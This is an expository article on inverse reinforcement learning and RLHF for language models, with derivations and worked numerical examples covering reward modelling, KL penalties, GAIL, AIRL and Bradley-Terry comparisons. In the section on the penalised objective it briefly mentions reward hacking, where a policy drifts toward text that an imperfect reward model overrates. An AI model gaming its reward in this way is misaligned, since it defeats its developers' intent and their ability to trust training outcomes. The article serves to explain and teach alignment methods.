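# Inverse reinforcement learning for aligning language models: learning rewards from demonstrations and preferences

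## What does it mean to infer a reward for a language model?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from examples of what someone did or chose. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores highly. Researchers first developed IRL for robots, vehicles and the study of natural behaviour. Much of the training that turns a raw language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) into a usable assistant uses the same idea.

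We infer the reward because nobody can write it down. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests acknowledging the delay, giving a reasonable explanation and naming a new deadline. Another suggests telling the professor that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A formula that counted polite words would favour grovelling, and one that counted all words would favour padding. Yet many people could write a decent response, and nearly everyone could pick the better of these two. A response that someone writes as an example to follow is called a demonstration, and a record that someone preferred one response to another is called a comparison.

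Part of the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where it is easy to list what a good driver cares about but hard to state exactly how those things trade off. Accuracy, brevity, tact and caution also trade off in a written answer, and the right balance varies from prompt to prompt. On what evidence to collect, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that users and annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that writing ideal answers at scale is far too expensive.

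### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a decision process. At each step, the learner takes an action in the current state, the reward function scores that action in that state, and a transition rule determines the next state. The learner chooses actions according to a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state.

Sun and van der Schaar fit text generation into this scheme with one short sentence. The starting state is the prompt "The color of the sky". An action is the choice of the next token, a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the language model gives the token "is" a probability of 0.8 (the numbers here are invented) and a random draw selects it. The state is now "The color of the sky is". Suppose "blue" then has a probability of 0.5 and comes up. The state becomes "The color of the sky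 is blue", and generation stops at an end marker or at a length limit. The two-token response had a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In general, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

So the language model *is* the policy, $\pi$, and it assigns a probability to every possible response as well as to every next token.

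The transition rule simply appends the chosen token to the text so far. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the process in the same way, with all the tokens so far as the state and concatenation as the rule. Friction and slipping wheels can make the same command take a robot to different places, but in text the next state is certain and known in advance. Sampling from a policy is enough to see which states it reaches.

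The process lacks a reward. Appending "blue" produces a longer sentence but no score. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can check the final answer, but no such program exists for the email to the professor. Even a seemingly technical setting can involve a judgement about quality. One example is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Sun and van der Schaar observe that when it is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300. A discount factor below 1 favours the shorter answer.

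A coarser description, adequate for many purposes, treats the whole response as a single action. In this description, called a contextual bandit, the policy receives a prompt, produces a complete answer, and gets one reward, and the episode ends. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) explains how the token-by-token process reduces to this form when the discount factor is 1 and the only reward arrives at the end. The simplification loses little information about the environment, because deterministic transitions leave no dynamics to explore, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. But it loses detail in the feedback, since a single low score for a 400-word answer with one false sentence does not show which sentence was false. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes the bandit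 view for this reason. In practice the two descriptions coexist. Some training algorithms compute a separate quantity for each token, but the underlying reward still scores the entire response, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

### Copying behaviour and explaining it

The obvious way to use a set of demonstrations is to copy them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by training the language model to give the demonstrated responses high probability, which means minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations. If "is" follows "The color of the sky" in the data, training raises the probability of "is" in that state. Roboticists call this procedure behaviour cloning, and it is the simplest kind of imitation learning.

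IRL instead uses the same data to infer a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. A separate round of reinforcement learning then uses that function to train a policy. The classic justification for this extra step is that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introductory article in The Gradient, quotes from the field's founding paper. For example, a description of what a driver is trying to achieve still applies on a new road, where the driver's habits may not. The benefit is more concrete for language models, because a reward can score answers that no demonstrator wrote. Developers can use it to train a different model or to discard weak candidates at inference time, as Sun and van der Schaar stress.

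They also make an older argument against pure copying. SFT fits the policy to states that the expert reached, but in use the policy continues from its own text, mistakes included. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it meets in use. One odd token can lead to a context unlike anything in the demonstrations, where another error is more likely. In the classical analysis that they cite, if a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, its number of errors over $T$ steps can grow like $T^2\epsilon$. Training on states that the policy itself reaches, where the expert supplies the right action, reduces the growth to $T\epsilon$. With 200 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 40 and 0.2.

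The quadratic figure is a worst case, so it is unclear how much compounding mistakes matter for text. Zeng and colleagues report a recent analysis in which the guarantees for cloning do not get worse with length if training minimises the SFT loss exactly. Exact minimisation is not achievable for neural networks, and the researchers know of no study of how the remaining error behaves. The worry about compounding mistakes is therefore a reason to test IRL against SFT, but it does not show which is better.

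Unlike copying, IRL has to choose among many rewards that explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any set of demonstrations perfectly but is useless. Other candidates are harder to dismiss. If an expert's answers are always both accurate and long, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length both fit them. The data alone cannot determine which reward is right, so every IRL method needs a further assumption to choose one.

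### From observed behaviour to chat assistants

The modern history has three main steps. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. It characterised all the rewards that fit a given policy and proposed choosing the one that best separates that policy from the alternatives. Later methods, such as maximum-entropy and adversarial IRL, use other criteria. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while a program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game learned to maximise it. The contractors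 gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method, which others had already tried on summaries, to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It used a wide range of requests, mostly from customers trying out early versions of the retrained model, which was named InstructGPT.

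The meaning of "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) has broadened over time. Christiano and colleagues used the term only for inferring rewards from demonstrations, and presented learning from comparisons as an alternative. Sun and van der Schaar count both as IRL because both infer an objective from observed human choices. The broader definition is more useful for language models, since developers usually have both kinds of data and want to learn a single reward from them.

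### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote demonstrations for prompts that came partly from customers and partly from the contractors themselves, about 13,000 prompts in all. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers.
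2. **Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team took a language model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), replaced its final layer so that it put out a single score, and trained it until the preferred response in each pair tended to score higher. The link between scores and choices was the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores.
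3. **Reinforcement learning.** On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the SFT model produced responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy in small steps towards higher scores.

The contractors then ranked the models' outputs, placing plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the SFT model, and the models trained in all three stages highest. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can improve a policy beyond what it learned from demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about whose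 preferences the reward reflects. Ouyang and colleagues describe the target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of "human values".

### The penalised objective and its solution

Stage three does not simply maximise the score. The reward model is an estimate, fitted to a limited set of responses, and a policy free to go anywhere would drift to text where the estimate is wrong and high (one form of reward hacking). So the objective includes a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

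$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}\!\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from $\pi$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers set. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty token by token without changing the total.

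If the policy could be any probability distribution whatever, this problem would have an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues state and on which much later work builds:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes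 the objective.

The number $\beta$ sets the penalty, in units of reward, for departing from the reference policy. In the example of the student's email, suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference policy gives the polite one 25% and the curt one 75%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 10$, the best policy gives the polite response 27%. This rises to 48% with $\beta = 1$, 71% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the best policy follow the reward closely, including its errors, while a large one keeps it close to the reference policy. The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, because $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant.

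Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text because there are too many possible responses. Zeng and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 16 billion responses of just two tokens. PPO and similar algorithms therefore approximate $\pi^*$ by sampling responses and adjusting the policy in small steps.

The same equation can also model the people who supplied the data. Zeng and colleagues assume that the demonstrator picks responses with exactly these probabilities, under an unknown reward. Inferring the reward then means searching for the $r$ that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. Because these probabilities depend on $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible responses, the search must also account for responses the demonstrator could have written but did not.

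## How is a reward recovered from demonstrations?

Every method for inferring a reward from demonstrations needs an assumption about how well the demonstrator performs. Suppose many people answer the same prompt, and 60% write response A, 30% write B and 10% write C. If the writers are perfect, the three responses must be equally good, but if they are fallible and write better responses more often, A is better than C. The data fit both assumptions, so they can't tell us which one is right.

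### An optimal demonstrator

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell took the demonstrator to be optimal. Let $R(s)$ be the unknown reward of state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from $s$ onwards. An optimal demonstrator's action must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. If $\pi(s)$ is the demonstrator's action and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, then for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

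$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the definition of an optimal action. The current reward $R(s)$ drops out because it is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes. Since $V$ is a weighted sum of the rewards of future states, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard linear programming solver can therefore search the set of rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

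If we assume the writer is optimal, A, B and C must tie for the highest reward, because an optimal writer never picks an inferior answer. This assumption discards most of the evidence, since the 60, 30 and 10 per cent shares have no effect on the rewards. Even a single careless answer among thousands would have to tie with the best ones.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a weaker assumption: the expert tries to maximise some reward but does not necessarily succeed. In exchange they restricted the form of the reward. They described each state by a list of $k$ features $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$ whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The value of a policy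 then depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\mu(\pi)$ is the list of feature expectations of policy $\pi$. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under *every* permitted choice of weights, including the true one. So the learner can perform as well as the expert without ever finding out what the expert wanted.

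Their algorithm reaches such a match in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

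The reward guessed in step 2 is used only to find the next policy. At the end, a person can pick a policy from the collection, or a program can mix several policies so that their average features match the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. This matters for text, which has an enormous number of possible states.

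Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator with 15 features, five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. For the "nice" style, which avoided collisions, the reward behind the chosen policy gave collisions a weight of −0.077. For the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.234. The learned policies resembled all five styles, but the match was rough in places. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could compare features and watch the driving but could not measure success directly. They could measure it in a grid world with a known reward, where their method came close to the expert's performance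 after far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions.

### A noisy demonstrator

Different policies can have the same feature averages. Suppose half of the demonstrated emails to a professor apologise and half name a new deadline. A policy matches these averages if half of its emails do both and the rest do neither, but also if half only apologise and the rest only name a deadline. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing, among all the distributions that match the feature averages, the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. For the emails, that distribution gives 25% to each of the four combinations, since nothing in the averages links apologies to deadlines. If the demonstrators did link them, the method could reflect this only through an additional feature for emails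 that do both.

When transitions are deterministic, as they are in text, the maximum-entropy distribution over complete paths $\zeta$ has a simple form:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ adds up the features along the path, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The demonstrator in this model makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Applied to the three responses, the model gives A a higher reward than B, and B a higher one than C.

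Normalising over whole paths affects the probability each path receives. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. An alternative model, which other researchers had used, chooses each action in proportion to the exponential of the best reward obtainable after it. It gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the overlapping routes, because it splits the probability equally between the two roads at the first junction. Text has the same structure, since many good answers share their opening words.

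To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road segment by its type, speed and number of lanes, and each turn by its direction, then learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips. On the 7,403 remaining trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Choosing the route with the shortest expected travel time reached 72.4%. The action-by-action model reached 77.3%, or 77.7% when used to find the route with the highest learned reward. The maximum-entropy model was thus only about one percentage point better than the action-by-action model at predicting a single route. Its advantage was clearer in the probability it assigned to the routes drivers took, with an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91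 for the action-by-action model.

Ziebart and colleagues' path formula is only an approximation when transitions are random. A successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles this randomness correctly by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The two versions are equivalent for text.

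### The gradient of the likelihood

A response is a path through the tokens, so the maximum-entropy model carries over directly to language models. It is a special case of the penalised policy $\pi^*$ from the previous section, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$ give back Ziebart and colleagues' formula. Let the reward $r_\phi$ now be a neural network with parameters $\phi$. The log-probability of a demonstrated response $y$ is

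$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x).$$

To make the demonstrations more probable, we need to know how this quantity changes with $\phi$. The reference policy is fixed, so the first term contributes nothing. The last term is the logarithm of a sum over all possible responses, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\phi \log Z_\phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)} \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}\, \frac{\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

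The weights in the sum are exactly the probabilities that $\pi^*$ assigns, which turns the sum into an average over responses from that policy. Averaging over the demonstrations, the gradient of the log-likelihood $L$ is

$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big] \Big).$$

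A step along this gradient raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers the reward of responses that the best policy under the current reward would produce. Where the two sets are alike, the effects cancel. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the demonstrators' average features and the policy's, so training stops when these averages match, which was Abbeel and Ng's goal.

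### Three responses, worked through

If responses A, B and C each have their own adjustable reward, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, then the gradient for each response is its share of the demonstrations minus its probability under $\pi^*$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demonstrations | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Best policy while all rewards are 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
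| First gradient | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Best policy after one step of size 1 | 42.6% | 31.6% | 25.8% |
| Final reward, up to a constant | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| Best policy under the final reward | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The first step slightly lowers the reward of B because people wrote it in 30% of cases, while the uniform policy would produce it in 33%. The steps continue until the best policy reproduces the demonstrated shares. The reward of each response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its demonstrated share to its reference probability, plus a constant that is the same for all three responses and has no effect on the policy. Without the constant, the reward of A is $\log(0.6 / 0.333) = 0.59$. If the rewards start at zero, the constant is 0.24, because the entries of each gradient add up to zero and the sum of the rewards therefore stays at zero.

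The final rewards depend on the assumptions as well as the data. With $\beta = 2$ they would be twice as large. With a reference policy that already produced 60, 30 and 10 per cent, they would all be equal. The reward of a fourth response that nobody wrote would fall without limit, since every step would lower it. For real prompts, the demonstrations omit nearly every possible response, including most of the good ones, so a separate reward for each response is useless in practice. A neural network uses shared parameters to score responses, so raising the reward of one good answer can also raise the rewards of similar answers that nobody wrote.

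### From two levels to a game

Computing $\pi^*$ after every step is easy for three responses, but for a language model each step would require a complete run of reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues write this as a two-level problem. The outer level searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under $\pi^*$, and the inner level finds $\pi^*$ for each candidate reward. The outer objective is the same one that supervised fine-tuning maximises, with the extra condition that the policy be optimal for some reward.

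Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by working backwards from the destination, one road segment at a time. This is efficient because different routes meet at the same junctions, so the calculation for a junction can be reused for every route through it. Once two responses from a language model diverge, they never reach the same state again, because the state contains all the tokens so far. Language-model methods therefore have to sample responses instead.

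Zeng and colleagues simplify the problem by turning it into a game. The proof in the previous section also gives the maximum of the penalised objective:

$$\beta \log Z_\phi(x) = \max_{\pi} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y')\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

Multiply the log-likelihood by $\beta$ and substitute this expression for the term with $Z$. The minus sign in front of the maximum turns it into a minimum. After dropping the reference term, which does not depend on the reward, we are left with

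$$\max_{\phi} \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y')\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The game no longer contains the intractable sum $Z$. Training adjusts the reward parameters to widen the gap between the average score of the demonstrations and that of the policy's own responses, and adjusts the policy to narrow the gap, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. In the three-response example, the value of the game rises from 0, when all rewards are zero, to 0.20 at the final rewards. With a finite set of demonstrations, the game approximates the original problem, and Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that the two solutions approach each other as the number of demonstrations grows.

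In practice, a program alternates between the two sides. It samples responses from the current policy and trains the reward model to score the demonstrations above them. Then it updates the policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in RLHF. For a fixed set of samples, the reward model can widen the gap without limit by multiplying all its scores. Zeng and colleagues suggest replacing the plain difference in scores with its log-sigmoid, $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This expression flattens once the demonstration scores well above the sample. It also turns each demonstration and sample into an artificial comparison in which the demonstration is always preferred.

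This substitution can erase differences in the learned reward, as the three responses show. Suppose the policy already matches the demonstrations, producing the responses 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A demonstration of A is paired with a sample of C in 6% of pairs ($0.6 \times 0.1$), and a demonstration of C is paired with a sample of A in another 6%. Because these comparisons are evenly split, a reward model fitted to them would score A and C the same. With the plain difference, the gradient is zero at this point, so the learned rewards don't change. The log-sigmoid version is therefore a practical approximation to maximum likelihood, and the learned reward depends on how long the reward model trains in each round.

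### GAIL and AIRL

A second line of work reached a similar game from generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks first developed to produce realistic images. In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator $D(x,y)$ to estimate the probability that a response is a demonstration rather than one of the policy's own. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that the discriminator rates as likely demonstrations. The text version that Zeng and colleagues present also includes an entropy term, which discourages the policy from always giving the same response.

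If the discriminator sees equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, and $p_E(y \mid x)$ is the frequency with which demonstrators write $y$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{p_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Against a uniform policy, the discriminator gives 0.64 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.23 for C. The log-odds of these probabilities, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20, the same as the final rewards in the table. They match those rewards only while the policy is uniform. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every response and no longer ranks A above C. GAIL therefore produces a good policy but no reward that a developer could use to train another model.

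Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves this by building the policy's own probability into the discriminator:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{\exp f(x,y)}{\exp f(x,y) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Only $f$ is learned here. When the policy matches the demonstrators and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, $\exp f$ must equal $\pi$, so $f$ equals $\log p_E$. For the three responses, $f$ is then −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. These values differ from the rewards in the table only by a constant, so $f$ still ranks the responses in the same order when training ends. Sun and van der Schaar class AIRL as inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL as imitation learning, because GAIL's goal is the behaviour itself. Fu and colleagues wanted rewards that would still work after a change in the environment's transitions. This matters less for text, where the transition rule never changes,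 but developers can still reuse the reward.

### Covering the demonstrations or concentrating on some

If the policy could match the demonstrators exactly, it would hardly matter how the algorithm measured the mismatch, since every sensible measure is zero for a perfect match. Real policies fall short, and the measure then decides which errors they make. Sun and van der Schaar describe adversarial imitation methods as minimising different divergences, which are measures of how far one probability distribution is from another. AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence, GAIL the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a variant named FAIRL the forward KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises the forward KL divergence, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The two KL divergences are

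$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\!\left[\log \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p_E(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The forward KL divergence averages over the demonstrations. It becomes very large if people often write a response that the policy almost never produces, so minimising it spreads the policy over everything in the data. The reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's own outputs. It becomes very large if the policy often produces something that people almost never write, but it penalises leaving out a common response much less. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. It penalises both errors but never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

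Suppose 49.5% of demonstrators give a short answer, 49.5% give a detailed one, and 1% give a garbled mixture of the two. A limited model can learn only one of two policies: a spread policy that gives each kind of answer one third of the time, or a concentrated policy that gives the short answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%.

| Divergence from the demonstrations | Spread policy | Concentrated policy |
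|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (SFT, FAIRL) | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Jensen-Shannon (GAIL) | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL (AIRL) | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL selects the policy that garbles a third of its answers, because that policy still gives detailed answers. Reverse KL selects the policy that almost never garbles an answer but also almost never gives a detailed one. Jensen-Shannon divergence selects the same policy as forward KL, though by a much smaller margin. Zeng and colleagues note that concentrating can be preferable when the aim is to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others. A user who asks one question needs one good answer, which favours the concentrated policy that reverse KL selects. A developer who wants varied stories, or wants to keep every reasonable approach to a problem available, has reason to prefer the more spread-out policy that forward KL selects.

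Reverse KL is also harder to minimise because it requires the probability that a demonstrator would write each of the policy's outputs, which no dataset records. SFT needs only the demonstrations, but a method based on reverse KL must sample from the policy and estimate these probabilities, which AIRL does with a discriminator.

The max-min game uses both directions of KL divergence. Its outer problem is maximum likelihood, which fits the reward by forward KL, so the reward has to account for every demonstrated response. Its inner problem is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence between the trained policy and $\pi^*$. A language model too limited to match $\pi^*$ may therefore produce only a few high-reward responses, even if the reward function rewards every kind of answer that people wrote.

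## How is a reward recovered from comparisons?

Learning from demonstrations is hard because it requires an intractable sum over all possible responses. When an annotator compares two responses, that sum has only two terms. But annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so we still need an assumption about how often they choose the worse response.

### Noisy judgements

The usual assumption comes from random utility models, which researchers first used for choices such as how people travel around a city. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the annotator perceives the reward plus noise, $r(x,y) + g$, and prefers the response with the higher total. The noise $g$ is independent for each response and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below $t$ is $F(t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$.

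Let $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. If the noise on $y_1$ equals $t$, the annotator prefers $y_1$ whenever the noise on $y_2$ is below $t + \Delta$, which has probability $F(t+\Delta)$. Averaging over $t$, whose density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $u = e^{-t}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1 + e^{-\Delta})\big)\, dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\, du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

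This is the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the noise to differences between annotators. Each annotator has fixed biases and would always give the same answer for a given pair, but annotators are assigned to pairs at random. The same formula would hold if one person's judgement varied from day to day. One label per pair isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

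To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, developers maximise the probability of the recorded verdicts. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes recovering a reward from comparisons as logistic regression on reward differences. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

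In the previous section, demonstrations gave responses A, B and C rewards of 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. Annotators who judge by these rewards would prefer A to B in 2/3 of comparisons, B to C in 3/4 and A to C in 6/7. Taking the logarithms of the corresponding odds (2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1) recovers the gaps between the rewards. Under this model, the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C, here 2 × 3 = 6. If annotators preferred A to C only 3 times out of 4, no set of rewards would fit all three pairs exactly. Groups of people can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a problem covered in the later section on disagreement.

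Comparisons can also score a response that is missing from the demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, the reward of the fourth response, D, fell without limit. If annotators compare D with A and split evenly, D gets the same reward as A. But if D loses every comparison, its reward again falls without limit, because lowering it further always makes the data slightly more probable.

### What a wrong label does

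Training on a comparison raises the reward of the preferred response and lowers the reward of the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to each reward has magnitude $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is the probability the model had assigned to the opposite preference. For the rewards above, the magnitudes are as follows.

| Pair | Reward gap | Predicted rate for the better response | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label |
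|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 1.10 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 1.79 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.86 |

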